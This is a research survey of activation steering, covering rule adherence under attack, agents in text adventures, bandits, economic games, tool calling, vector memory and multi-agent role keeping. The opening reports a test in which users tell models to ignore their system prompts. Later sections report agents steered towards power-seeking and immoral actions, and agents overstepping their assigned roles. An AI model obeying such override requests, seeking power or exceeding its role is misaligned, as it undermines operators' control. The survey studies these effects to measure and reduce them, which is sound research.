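The case for steering is strongest when the model may stop following its prompt. Wu, Yu and colleagues gave models 20 rules about what to leave out of their answers, then had the user tell the model to ignore its system prompt. They scored how well the model kept to the rules while still giving fluent, relevant answers. On Gemma-3-27B, a system prompt placed before the user's message scored 0.275 out of 2 and one placed after it scored 0.135, while a steering vector scored 0.734. The attack worked better on larger models, perhaps because they are better at following instructions, including the attacker's. In a separate test without an attack, prompting suppressed ordinary concepts better than steering did, by 1.258 to 1.031.

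A prompt's effect can also weaken during a long conversation. Xenos and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on five concepts in 20-turn conversations. With a system prompt, the share of replies that were fluent and still included the concept fell from 91% to 71%. With CCS steering it fell from 93% to 80%, but with ordinary mean-difference steering it fell from 36% to 10%, as the model got stuck repeating itself. Of these two steering methods, only CCS outperformed the prompt, and five concepts are a small sample.

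Operators can combine steering with prompting. When Heyman and Vandeputte used one of their single-layer vectors alongside prompting, Mistral 7B followed 85.5% of format instructions, up from 61.8% with prompting alone, but coherence fell from 81.5 to 75.5. On Gemma-2-9B, the share of instructions followed rose from 85.7% to 93.1% with almost no loss of coherence.

Researchers also steer to find out what a direction does, and for that purpose it doesn't matter much whether prompting gives better control. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with features "controlled damage" and consider it less useful in a finished product, but they defend it as an experiment. A feature that is active on posts about baseball may track something else those posts share. If the model starts writing about baseball when they turn the feature up, the label describes an effect of the feature as well as a pattern in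 the data. A prompt about baseball can't test this because it changes many features at once.

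## Can steering change an agent's decisions as well as its text?

Most tests so far scored the text a model wrote. With an agent, researchers also have to check whether the change in the text leads to a different action. They have done this mostly in games, where software can record every choice and often a score.

### Power-seeking and immorality in text adventures

Zou and colleagues used MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text-adventure games. At each step, the agent reads a passage of the story and picks one of the listed actions. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the scoring. The power score adds up the player's gains in physical energy, money, social influence and influence over other characters' well-being. The immorality score counts violations such as deception, theft and killing. Lower scores are better, and an agent that picks its actions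 at random scores 100 on both.

Zou and colleagues used LoRRA, which trains the effect of steering into a model's weights. They pushed one version of each model towards immorality and power-seeking, and another away from both. The training texts were again ordinary instructions, so the models were not trained on the games. Each version played the 30 games in the test set.

| Model | Reward | Power | Immorality |
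|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-Chat 7B, pushed towards both traits | 16.8 | 108.0 | 110.0 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat 7B, no control | 19.5 | 106.2 | 100.2 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat 7B, pushed away from both traits | 19.4 | 100.0 | 93.5 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat 13B, pushed towards both traits | 17.6 | 105.5 | 97.6 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat 13B, no control | 17.7 | 105.4 | 96.6 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat 13B, pushed away from both traits | 18.8 | 99.9 | 92.4 |

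Steering against the two traits lowered both scores by 4 to 7 points in both models without noticeably reducing the reward. Steering toward them raised the smaller model's immorality score by nearly 10 points but hardly affected the larger model. Zou and colleagues give no error bars, so differences of a point or two may be chance. The reductions are more convincing because they appear in both models, and they show that LoRRA changed which actions the agents chose.

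The effect is small, though. Mujtaba and colleagues tested other agents on ten of the 30 games, which allows a rough comparison. An agent trained by reinforcement learning to earn points scored 164 for power and 162 for violations. LLaMA 2 7B scored 101 and 104, and adding an ethical statement to its prompt lowered these to 99 and 97. The statement thus reduced violations about as much as LoRRA had reduced immorality, but it reduced power less than LoRRA had. Agents that used the benchmark's own labels to avoid one kind of violation reduced that kind much further, to between 16 and 44.

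The stable reward is also less impressive than it looks, because the model had little to lose by behaving better. In Mujtaba and colleagues' test, LLaMA 2 7B earned 12.8 points, barely more than the random agent's 12.0. The reward-trained agent earned 29.7. Mujtaba and colleagues mixed that agent's action probabilities equally with those from a set of ethical classifiers, without changing any activations. On average, its violations fell from 162 to 100, but its points fell to 15.6.

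### An agent that settles too early

Rahn and colleagues studied a much simpler decision, where it is possible to work out how much evidence a good player needs. They designed their method, Entropic Activation Steering (EAST), for the two-button agent described in the first section. The agent faces a two-armed bandit, a standard problem named after slot machines. Each button has its own average score, and each press gives a random number of points drawn from a normal distribution around that average, with a standard deviation of 10. The agent has to find the better button while scoring as many points as it can, so it must balance exploring (trying a button to learn about it) against exploiting (pressing the one that looks best).

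Rahn and colleagues prompted an agent running on Mixtral-8x7B to explore enough to be fully confident and to write a thought before each action. They ran it 65 times on each of three pairs of buttons. The averages were 95 and 105 for the first pair, 99 and 101 for the second, and 100 and 100 for the third.

The agent usually committed to one button after a few presses, whichever pair it faced. That is reasonable for 95 and 105, but not for 99 and 101. Even if an agent divided 50 presses equally, the difference between its two observed averages would have a standard deviation of

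10 × √(1/25 + 1/25) ≈ 2.8

which is more than the true difference of 2. The agent nevertheless often committed to the worse button. In one run with equal buttons, it kept writing that it would check the other button occasionally, and went on pressing the first.

Rahn and colleagues expect a rational agent to keep exploring indefinitely when the two buttons are equal, which makes equal buttons a good test of overconfidence. But they are a poor way to measure whether overconfidence loses an agent points, because committing to either button earns the same score.

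To measure how undecided the agent was, they generated 25 completions in every round, extracted the action from each, and computed the action entropy:

H = −Σ p(a)·log p(a)

p(a) is the share of valid completions in which the agent chose action a. If the agent chooses the same button in all 25, the entropy H is 0. If it chooses one button in 20 and the other in 5, H is 0.50, and an even split gives the maximum of log 2, or about 0.69. In all three settings, the agent's entropy dropped quickly over the rounds.

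### Why temperature hardly changes the choice

Raising the sampling temperature didn't stop the agent from committing early, which may be because temperature has little effect on a choice the model strongly favors. The software divides every token's score by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities. Suppose the agent has written "I choose Button" and the token "1" scores 8 points higher than "2". The chance of sampling "2" is about 0.03% at temperature 1 and still less than 2% at temperature 2. Closer decisions, such as which adjective to use in the thought, change much more, and thousands of unsuitable tokens become a little more likely at every step. The text can therefore become incoherent before the choice of button changes.

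Rahn and colleagues also looked at when the agent made its choice. They cut off a response after each token, generated 20 continuations from each point, and counted how often the agent ended up choosing the first button. In round 4 of one run, the words of the thought gradually determined the choice. In round 17, every version of the thought led to the same button. Varying the words of such a thought can't make the action more random.

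### A vector weighted by entropy

EAST weights each example by its action entropy. A mean difference requires two groups of examples, such as honest and dishonest ones, but action entropy is continuous, and splitting it into "high" and "low" would lose information.

Rahn and colleagues started from the prompts of the 65 runs with equal buttons, up to 50 from each. For every prompt, they recorded the activation z at the last token, just before the agent began its thought, and estimated the entropy h from the 25 completions. The steering vector is

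u = (1/Z) Σₖ Σₜ hₖₜ·(zₖₜ − z̄ₖ)

where k numbers the runs, t numbers the rounds, z̄ₖ is the average activation in run k, and Z is the sum of all the entropies. As an example, take a single run with three rounds and activations of two numbers. The agent starts undecided and ends certain.

| Round | Activation | Minus the run's average (1, 1) | Entropy | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (2, 0) | 0.69 | (1.38, 0) |
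| 2 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0.33 | (0, 0) |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | (−2, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) |

The weighted activations add up to (1.38, 0). Dividing by the total entropy of 1.02 gives u ≈ (1.35, 0). The vector points along the first number, which falls as the agent becomes more certain, and has no component along the second, which never changes.

Without the subtraction, the result would have been about (2.35, 1), and adding it would also have changed the second number unnecessarily. In a real run, the activations have much in common that is unrelated to uncertainty, such as the particular results the agent has seen. Rahn and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that they had to subtract each run's average for the vectors to work.

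The formula generalises the usual method. A mean difference between two equally large groups is, apart from its length, a sum in which one group has the weight +1 and the other −1. Entropies are never negative, so it may seem that EAST subtracts nothing. But a little algebra shows that, within a run,

Σₜ hₜ·(zₜ − z̄) = Σₜ (hₜ − h̄)·zₜ

where h̄ is the run's average entropy. The effective weight of each activation is therefore how much more undecided than usual the agent was. In the example, the average entropy is 0.34 and the weights are 0.35, −0.01 and −0.34. If half the rounds had an entropy of 0.69 and the other half had 0, all the weights would be 0.345 or −0.345, and u would point in the same direction as the ordinary mean difference.

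Entropy falls during a run, so the prompts with high entropy are mostly early ones with a short history. The vector may therefore partly encode that little has happened yet, which would also make the agent explore but isn't quite the same as uncertainty about which button is better.

### What the vector changed

Rahn and colleagues steered the agent by adding the vector at every token it generated, mostly at layer 16 and with a strength of 2. The vector came from rounds with equal buttons, but they tested it on 100 prompts from random rounds with unequal ones. As they raised the strength, action entropy increased considerably over a wide range before the agent stopped producing valid actions. Raising the temperature had almost no effect on entropy. In full runs, the steered agent was much less likely to commit early.

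The effect was greatest in the middle of the network and peaked at layer 16. As a control, Rahn and colleagues used a shuffled version of the vector, as Zou and colleagues had done for memorised quotations. The shuffled vector didn't change the entropy, so the effect depends on the vector's direction.

Steering also changed the agent's written reasoning. After one high result, the unsteered agent wrote that this justified its confidence in Button 2 and pressed it again. Given the same history, the steered agent noted how much the results for both buttons varied and went back to Button 1. Across many runs, the words most typical of the unsteered agent included "reinforces", "superior" and "maximize", while those typical of the steered agent included "variance", "volatile" and "uncertainty".

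It isn't clear whether the new words caused the new choices. A model caches intermediate results for earlier tokens and reuses them for later ones. Rahn and colleagues left the steered activations in place until the agent had acted, so the vector could affect the choice through the visible words or through this cache. They did not separate the two routes, but *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) describes a way to do so. In the first run, the model writes text while steered and then makes a choice with steering off. In the second, the model processes the same text again without any steering and then makes the choice. Any effect that remains in the second run must come from the words, and any further effect in the first run comes from the cache.

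They tested whether the vector depends on the story in the prompt. They replaced the buttons with slot machines and the points with dollars, made a second vector from that version, and tried both vectors on both tasks. All four combinations raised the entropy. The method also worked on DBRX, another open model, which committed early in the same way.

However, the two stories are very similar, since both offer two numbered options whose names don't indicate which is better. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) studies how action names bias a model's exploration, in scenarios that include a farm and clothing recommendations. If an agent prefers an option because of its name, a vector for uncertainty about past results may not be enough to make it try the others.

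### Does more exploration earn more?

Rahn and colleagues' main results cover the steered agent's entropy and choices, but not how many points it earned. More entropy doesn't always lead to more points. If the two buttons average 95 and 105 points, an agent that pressed each one half the time would have the maximum entropy but earn about 100 points per press. An agent that tried both a few times and then stayed with the better one would earn close to 105.

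Good bandit algorithms explore less as they learn more. A standard one, Upper Confidence Bound (UCB), chooses the option with the highest value of

average reward so far + c·√(log t / n)

where t is the number of rounds so far, n is how often the algorithm has tried that option, and c sets how much it explores. The second term shrinks with every try. EAST applies the same strength in round 50 as in round 1. An operator could lower the strength over time, but would then have to decide how quickly, which is the very problem that UCB solves.

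More recent studies that do measure performance have mostly trained models instead of steering them. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) fine-tuned models by reinforcement learning on bandits with ten options. A 1-point bonus for any action not yet tried in the episode narrowed the gap between the model and UCB. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) reviews other remedies, including fine-tuning and support from an explicit algorithm. It also describes a study that found running a classical exploration algorithm inside a language model could be substantially more effective than prompting alone.

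An agent's performance can also improve without more exploration. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) trained models on bandits, some by imitating UCB and some by reinforcement learning. Their average regret (the reward lost by not always choosing the best option) fell, but they had mainly learned more sophisticated ways to exploit what they already knew. Measuring entropy is therefore a poor substitute for measuring reward.

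An agent can also explore for more than one reason. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) examined a game in which players combine elements to discover new ones. A player can try an element because its results are uncertain, or because it is likely to open up many further combinations, which the study calls empowerment. In Llama 3.1 70B, information about uncertainty and the information that best predicted the model's choices were both strongest in the earliest layers, while information about empowerment appeared later. This may explain why the model's exploration was driven mainly by uncertainty. A vector that increases uncertainty would strengthen that tendency but would not make the model choose elements for their empowerment.

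*Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026) found a direction for a different kind of exploration. When a model searches its memory for items, it can continue with items related to the last one or switch to a new cluster. At layer 26 of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, adding the direction raised the switching rate from 0.29 to 0.70, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 0.07. The researchers compared these effects with those of random noise. The effect's strength varied by model and layer, and adding the direction worked more consistently than subtracting it. This supports the idea that steering can control exploration, but the measure is again how often the model switches, not how well it searches.

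### Generosity and cooperation

Economic games test decisions that affect another player. In the Dictator Game, one player receives $100 and decides how much to give to a second player, who has no say. In the Trust Game, the first player sends some of their money to the second player, the game multiplies it, and the second player decides how much to return.

In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) built an altruism vector for Qwen 2.5-7B. They had the model answer 50 moral dilemmas with instructions to be altruistic or self-interested, and took the mean difference between the two sets of activations. None of the training material involved the games used to test the vector. Adding the vector at a strength of 3 raised the average gift in the Dictator Game from $15 to $55.

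Making the model more selfish was harder. Subtracting the vector slightly reduced generosity at strengths down to −2, but past that point the offers in two games rose again. The model's replies also became less coherent at high strengths in either direction. Sun and Zhang suspect that altruism and selfishness may not be opposite ends of one direction.

They also found cases where steering changed the text and the decision by different amounts, or in opposite directions. In one game, the model has caused another player to lose $100 and decides how much to pay back. As the steering strength rose from 0 to 5, the replies' altruism score, as rated by a language model, tripled, but the payment rose by only half. In Trust Games with a partner who had earlier returned nothing, a forgiveness vector would have seemed to work if judged by the text alone, because the replies sounded more forgiving,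 but the model sent less money. At high strengths, it wrote about rebuilding confidence in small steps and sent around $30.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, measured the decision more directly, from the probabilities of the tokens for different amounts. They gave Llama 3.1 8B two versions of the Dictator Game that differed in a single word, "generous" or "selfish". They then used sparse autoencoders to find features whose activity differed between the two, and kept those that differed in the same way across eight rewordings. The steering vector for each layer is

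f = Σ Δfᵢ·dᵢ

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i and Δfᵢ is how much more active it was in the generous version.

The vector came only from the Dictator Game, but it had similar effects in three other games. In the Trust Game, the average investment rose from 16.4% of the money to 43.2% when Zhang and colleagues added the vector, and fell to 2.8% when they subtracted it. To check whether the vector simply makes the model write larger numbers, they also tried it on three short arithmetic puzzles, and the answers hardly changed.

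Zhang and colleagues divided the features by whether they were more active on tasks that need several steps of reasoning or on quick judgements, such as whether a review is positive. They then ran the generous prompt and replaced the values of one group with those from the selfish prompt. Replacing the reasoning features lowered the average gift by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for the quick-judgement features and 0.6 for a random set of the same size.

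Whether a more generous agent earns more depends on the other player. If the Trust Game triples the investment x, as in Sun and Zhang's version, and the partner returns a share r of the tripled amount, the investor ends up with

100 − x + 3·r·x

Raising the investment x from 16.4 to 43.2 increases the investor's money from 108.2 to 121.6 if the partner returns half, but reduces it from 83.6 to 56.8 if the partner returns nothing. In the Dictator Game, each extra dollar given leaves the giver with one dollar less. These experiments show that steering can change how an agent treats others, but they used single decisions and did not show that steering makes the agent a better player.

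### One direction for cooperation

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a game in which individual and shared interests conflict. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) uses a version in which each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing alone.

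Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found a direction in Llama 3 8B that controls this choice. Besides adding it in the usual way, they used a third kind of edit, clamping, which sets the reading to a fixed value c:

h' = h − (h·v)v + c·v

Clamping projects the direction out and then adds back a chosen amount, c, so every prompt ends up with the same value along that direction. It was applied at only one layer, at the last token before the decision. As c increased over twenty values from −30 to 30, the probability of cooperating rose steadily from 0.000 to 0.925, and the model's text stayed fluent throughout. With plain addition at three layers, the probability reached 0.821 at a strength of 10, but the text had visibly worsened by that strength.

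This control is unusually precise, but the direction is hard to reproduce. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos repeated the extraction on three new sets of prompts, they got three vectors that were nearly identical to each other but almost at right angles to the original. Clamping along one of these had little effect, and the probability of cooperating never rose above 0.51, even at c = 30.

The direction also probably does not represent cooperation in general. In the Stag Hunt, two players do best if both hunt a stag, but hunting a hare is safer. A direction for cooperation should favour the stag, yet adding this one moved the model towards the hare. The direction also gave no gradual control in a fourth game or in the Battle of the Sexes, where two players want to meet but prefer different events.

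The wording of the game also strongly affects cooperation. Three larger models, with 32 to 72 billion parameters, cooperated in every round of the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma when they answered without reasoning first. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square" in a neutrally worded version, cooperation fell to between 36% and 52%. The late rise towards cooperation they had seen inside the 8B model also disappeared. They conclude that the words trigger cooperation. An operator who finds a direction for cooperation in a game that uses these words can't assume that it will work in a business negotiation where nobody uses them.

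In a single round, an agent steered to cooperate always earns less than it would by defecting. If the other player cooperates with probability q, cooperating earns 3q on average and defecting earns 1 + 4q. Over many rounds, cooperation can still earn more if the other player responds to it. In 50-round games without steering, pairs of larger models cooperated throughout and earned 3 points each per round. When one of them played against the 8B model, which usually defects, both soon defected and earned about 1 point each per round. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos applied steering only to single decisions with prepared histories, so it remains untested whether steering could turn this mutual defection into sustained cooperation.

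### Acting on beliefs about an opponent

The experiments on cooperation changed an agent's tendencies, while Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, tried to change what the agent represents about its opponent. They used Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b. In their simplest game, two players each pick A or B every round. The opponent picks A with a fixed probability, which the model has to infer from earlier rounds. They also tested a form of poker and The Chameleon, a word game in which one player has a hidden role.

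The researchers trained probes to predict the hidden facts, such as the opponent's strategy or card, from the activations. In four of five tests, the probes were more accurate than the models' answers to direct questions. They then used the probes' directions as steering vectors. If the model acts on what the probe detects, steering it towards a different opponent should make it play as it would against that opponent.

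Steering changed the agents' decisions only weakly. In the A-or-B game, it brought the model's choices closer to the target in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. In poker, steering gpt-oss-20b did no better than chance. Steering in Chameleon also performed at chance level, but the vector there came from the model's word representations instead of a trained probe, and it had been poor at detecting the secret word.

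The choice of vector may explain part of this, because a probe's direction often steers poorly even when it detects well. Sobotka and colleagues acknowledge that the probe's direction may be only one part of a richer representation on which the models base their choices.

The researchers didn't try to improve the models' play by steering, but they did calculate how much it could improve if the models chose the best response to the probe's estimate of what the opponent would do. Suppose that A earns 6 points if the opponent plays A and 2 if the opponent plays B, that B earns 3 and 4, and that the probe puts the chance of the opponent playing A at 70%. The best response is A, because it earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8 on average, while B earns 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 = 3.3. Choosing this way would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. For Llama 3.1 70B, it would have achieved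 96.2% of the possible improvement. Ordinary software can do this calculation outside the model, so the result doesn't depend on whether the probe's direction is good for steering.

Stating the estimate of the opponent in the prompt affected the model's choices more than relying on its internal representation did, but it didn't reliably raise the payoff. One reason for the poor play was a preference for the letter A. When the best response was A, the models often gave it a probability above 0.9, but when the best response was B, they gave B a much lower probability. When Sobotka and colleagues swapped the labels, the preference followed the letter, not the position in the list. Changing a model's estimate of its opponent can't fully correct this kind of error, because the error arises when the model turns the estimate into an action. Some newer models make fewer such errors. For GPT-5.4 mini,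 the gap between stated beliefs and choices largely closed in games with two actions but reappeared in games with three.

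## Can steering improve tool use, memory and teamwork in agents?

In a bandit task, the agent makes the same kind of choice in every round, so one steering vector can work throughout. An agent that shops online or writes software has to search, plan, act and check its work, and steering that helps it search may keep it from finishing. The parser also has to be able to read the agent's commands. Suppose steering garbles 2% of them. If the agent can't retry, its chance of getting through 30 steps without a garbled command is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. Each step also becomes part of the context for the next, so steering one decision changes the context for all later ones.

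### Deciding whether to call a tool

Agents often call tools they don't need, for example by running code for a sum they could do without it. Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*. They told the model to begin every step with three hash signs and a heading: Reasoning, Code, Search, AskUser or Final Response. The model picks its next action when it writes the word after the hash signs, so they edited the activation only at the hash signs, in one layer near the middle of the network.

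To build the vectors, they had GPT-4o write 60 worked examples with these headings, and ran the models they wanted to steer on the examples. The vector for a tool is

v = (1/N) Σ (rᵢ − tᵢ)

where rᵢ is the average activation at the Reasoning headings in example i, and tᵢ is the average at the headings for that tool. Averaging within each example first keeps a long example with many headings from dominating. Adding v should make the model more likely to reason than to call the tool, and projecting v out should do the opposite.

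Chen and colleagues tested five models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on a benchmark called SMART. An agent can often solve the benchmark's math problems without code, but it must search the web for recent facts to answer the Time questions and ask the user for missing details in the Intention tasks. The table shows three of the models.

| Model and task | Tool calls per question: unsteered / added / projected out | Accuracy (%): unsteered / added / projected out |
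|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 1.93 / 0.35 / 2.25 | 51.0 / 48.3 / 48.8 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B, mathematics | 2.35 / 0.52 / 2.66 | 46.0 / 43.5 / 39.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, mathematics | 3.53 / 0.82 / 4.31 | 67.5 / 63.2 / 60.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Time | 2.05 / 1.50 / 3.87 | 56.0 / 45.0 / 44.0 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B, Time | 1.19 / 1.20 / 1.87 | 59.0 / 47.0 / 45.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Time | 2.08 / 1.90 / 2.99 | 63.0 / 49.0 / 48.0 |

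In mathematics, adding the vector removed 77% to 92% of the calls. Accuracy fell by less than 5 points in four models, but by 10.6 points in the fifth, Mistral Small (24 billion parameters). On the Time questions, all five models lost 10 to 14 points.

The need for outside information, which is Chen and colleagues' explanation for the larger losses, can't fully account for them. Mistral Nemo searched as often as before and still lost 12 points, and the models also lost 9 to 15 points when projection made them search more. The edits may have harmed something besides the decision to search. The prompt could also be responsible, since the unsteered models appear to have used the benchmark's original tool prompt instead of the one with headings.

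One follow-up test avoids this problem by using the same headings with and without steering. Steering cut Llama 3.1 8B's tool calls in mathematics from 3.15 to 0.23 per problem, while its accuracy barely changed, from 50.8% to 49.5%. The vector also worked when the tool had other names. It removed 70% of calls when the heading was "Action_B", so it did more than suppress the word "Code".

The format still mattered a lot. When the model had to write its actions as JSON, a strict data format, the vector from the headings removed 64% of the calls and left accuracy at about 33%. A vector made from JSON examples was better judged only by the number of tool calls, removing 73%, but accuracy fell to 1% because the model often produced malformed JSON.

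In the 70B model, a probe distinguished Code headings from Reasoning headings perfectly on held-out examples, but its direction again worked poorly for steering. With vectors of equal length, the model made 1.24 calls per problem when steered with the probe's direction, 0.24 with the mean difference and 1.68 with a random direction.

These results are much stronger than those of Okcu and colleagues, who could hardly redirect an agent's moves in a grid by adding a vector. Chen and colleagues suggest that the headings help by concentrating the decision in one token. An agent that reaches a decision over many sentences has no such token to steer.

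It is less clear that this requires a steering vector. The prompt already included an instruction to use tools only when necessary, but the study doesn't compare steering with a stricter prompt or with removing the tool, the simplest way to stop the calls. Steering would have an advantage if it removed only unnecessary calls. It didn't on the Intention tasks, where Llama 3.1 8B asked roughly a third as many questions and recovered far fewer of the missing details.

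### Storing experience as vectors

Putting lessons from earlier attempts in an agent's prompt can help it without retraining, but the text takes up space and the agent may not follow it. In *Neural Procedural Memory*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026) stored the lessons as activations instead.

They had the model attempt each practice task 16 times. When some attempts succeeded and others failed, they paired successes with failures and recorded the activation at the last token of each attempt. Hard tasks may produce no successes, so they also contrasted the steps in failed attempts that repeated a command or caused an error message with the remaining steps in those attempts.

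For a new task, the software finds the eight most similar practice tasks and uses PCA to combine their contrasts into one vector. It normally uses the contrasts between whole attempts. If successful attempts at the similar tasks were more than 1.5 times as long as the benchmark's average, it uses the contrasts between steps instead, because agents more often fail long tasks by getting stuck in a loop. It then adds the vector at three layers for every token the agent generates.

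The software also limits the strength by how much steering changes the model's next-token probabilities:

a* = the largest a for which KL(p₀, p_a) ≤ ε

Here p₀ gives the probabilities without steering, p_a gives them at strength a, and ε is a fixed limit. If strengths of 1, 2 and 4 produce divergences of 0.02, 0.08 and 0.4, and the limit is 0.1, the software chooses 2. (The Dyn method described earlier uses the divergence itself as the strength.) The limit should help to keep commands readable, but it may also prevent steering from correcting a wrong command when the model is confident about it, because that requires a large change in the probabilities.

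Zhao and colleagues tested the method on household tasks, online shopping, school science experiments and a grid world. They compared it with baselines that included two kinds of written memory (general insights and step-by-step workflows) and two fixed vectors computed from the whole dataset. The table gives the average score over the four benchmarks.

| Memory | MiniCPM3-4B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
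|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.60 | 28.14 | 30.63 |
| Written insights | 28.53 | 29.86 | 31.84 |
| Written workflows | 32.68 | 34.23 | 37.90 |
| Fixed vector (Contrastive Activation Addition) | 18.58 | 16.84 | 22.79 |
| Fixed vector (Mass-Mean) | 24.71 | 26.04 | 31.89 |
| Neural Procedural Memory | 28.87 | 31.39 | 36.32 |
| Neural Procedural Memory and workflows | 34.47 | 37.60 | 41.89 |

The retrieved vectors helped all three models, while one of the fixed vectors made every model perform worse than it did with no memory. Using one vector for a whole benchmark evidently works poorly for these tasks, although the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of retrieval from that of the cap.

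Written workflows still did better on average, and beat the vectors in nine of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark. The vectors' clearest wins were in the grid world, where workflows lowered the scores of both Qwen models. Using both kinds of memory gave the best averages, but the gain over workflows alone can be small. On the household tasks, Qwen3-8B succeeded 62.69% of the time with workflows and 66.42% with both. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 134 tasks, which would make the difference five tasks.

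Zhao and colleagues argue that an agent can understand a written procedure and still fail to carry it out. In their example, an agent had to put two CDs in a safe but could carry only one at a time. Given a written workflow, it tried to pick up the second CD, got an error, and then kept trying to put away a CD it wasn't holding. With steering, it made the same first mistake, but then delivered one CD and went back for the other. This is one selected case, and the overall scores don't suggest that text is generally the weaker form of memory.

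The method also doesn't start responding noticeably faster. Reading the written memory raised the time before the first token to about 294 milliseconds. Steering avoided most of that reading, but finding the vector and its strength brought the total to 293 milliseconds. The method instead saves space in the prompt. Each stored attempt takes up 45 kilobytes for Qwen3-4B, regardless of its length.

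Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that using the same vector throughout a task is a limitation. Looking for an object and putting it away may need different steering, and a written workflow can describe both. The vector may also capture little of the procedure, since the last token of a successful attempt may mainly reflect that the task is finished rather than how the agent finished it. The three models are small, and larger ones may follow written workflows more reliably.

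### Keeping agents to their roles

Some systems divide a job among several agents, each with its own instructions. ChatDev and MetaGPT imitate a software company, with agents in roles such as chief executive, programmer and code reviewer. Agents sometimes do each other's work. For example, a reviewer that should only comment may rewrite the whole program, leaving the next agent with two versions. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your Own Role*, call this role overstepping. In ChatDev with Qwen2.5-7B, tasks with overstepping took 86% longer and had lower quality scores. Harder tasks might cause both the overstepping and the delay, so these figures alone don't show how much harm overstepping does.

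Their method, Dynamic Role Activation Steering (DRAS), uses a separate vector and detector for each role. The vector is the average change in the last token's activation when the role's instructions are added to the prompt. The detector is a probe trained on activations from replies that kept to the role and replies that overstepped it. At every token, DRAS computes

h' = h + α·p·v

where p is the detector's estimated probability of overstepping and α sets the maximum strength. With α at 1.2, the value for Qwen, the strength is 0.12 when p is 0.1 and 1.08 when p is 0.9. Since v comes from the role instructions, the edit strengthens the effect of a prompt that is already there.

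Yang and colleagues prepared the vectors and detectors on one set of programming tasks and tested them on 1,200 tasks from another. They steered only the roles that often overstepped, such as the chief executive and the reviewer in ChatDev. The table shows the results for ChatDev with Qwen2.5-7B.

| Method | Tasks with overstepping (%) | Quality (0–1) | Time per task (seconds) | Tokens per task |
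|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original role instructions | 42.67 | 0.755 | 341 | 37,700 |
| Instructions with two examples | 25.92 | 0.813 | 294 | 31,900 |
| GPT-4o checks each reply and asks for a new one | 15.25 | 0.811 | 461 | 51,300 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | 11.50 | 0.830 | 228 | 26,100 |
| DRAS | 7.75 | 0.838 | 211 | 24,300 |

DRAS did best on every measure here. In MetaGPT with Llama 3.1 8B, it reduced overstepping from 25.33% to 7.83% of tasks. The overstepping measurements seem sound, since GPT-4o's labels matched blind human labels in at least 96% of 100 sampled replies. Quality is a weaker measure because it doesn't test whether the program does what the user asked. It averages whether the program is free of placeholders, whether it runs, and how similar a language model's representations of the code and the request are.

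Adding two examples to the prompt, one of keeping to the role and one of overstepping it, produced between 37% and 69% of DRAS's quality gain, depending on the system and model. This required no access to the model's internals, and a more carefully written prompt might have done better.

The detector helped mainly by protecting replies that needed no correction. When steering strength was constant, agents overstepped in only 5.92% of ChatDev tasks, fewer than with DRAS, but quality fell to 0.821 and the agents occasionally wrote nonsense. When the detector switched the vector fully on or off, they overstepped in 9.83% of tasks and quality was 0.822. In one example, the detector's estimate began to rise before the reviewer started to write code, so DRAS could act before the next agent saw any of the code.

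The problem may matter less for stronger models, because overstepping became rarer as model size increased. However, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model still overstepped in 35.8% of tasks. Yang and colleagues tested steering only on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

### Steering with messages instead of vectors

Some researchers also use "steering" for methods that don't edit activations. In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026), a second language model monitors an agent as it works and sends it written guidance. The second model could therefore, in principle, supervise an agent built on a closed model.

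The supervisor is Qwen3-8B, and the agent it supervises is an older Qwen model that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. The agent may, for example, keep searching for the same film after it has found the actress it needs. At each step, the supervisor makes a quick judgement about whether to intervene, using the probabilities of the tokens "yes" and "no". It reasons at length and writes a message only if the answer is likely to be yes. Shen and colleagues trained both the judgement and the message writing by reinforcement learning, comparing how the same task turned out with and without an intervention.

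Without the supervisor, the agent's average score over seven sets of questions was 42.70. The supervisor raised it by only 1.84 points without this training and by 6.66 points with it, when the trained supervisor intervened about once per task. More frequent interventions increased the gain to as much as 17.11 points.

Supervising a team of five agents was harder. The supervisor saw only what one agent passed to the next, and could add a note or send the work back. When it intervened at every handoff, the untrained supervisor lowered the score by 7.14 points and more than doubled the number of steps, while the trained one raised it by 5.34 points. So written guidance can also hurt a team's performance if it comes at the wrong moment. Shen and colleagues used different tasks and measures from the role study, so their results can't show whether messages or vectors work better.

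### Steering a robot's movements

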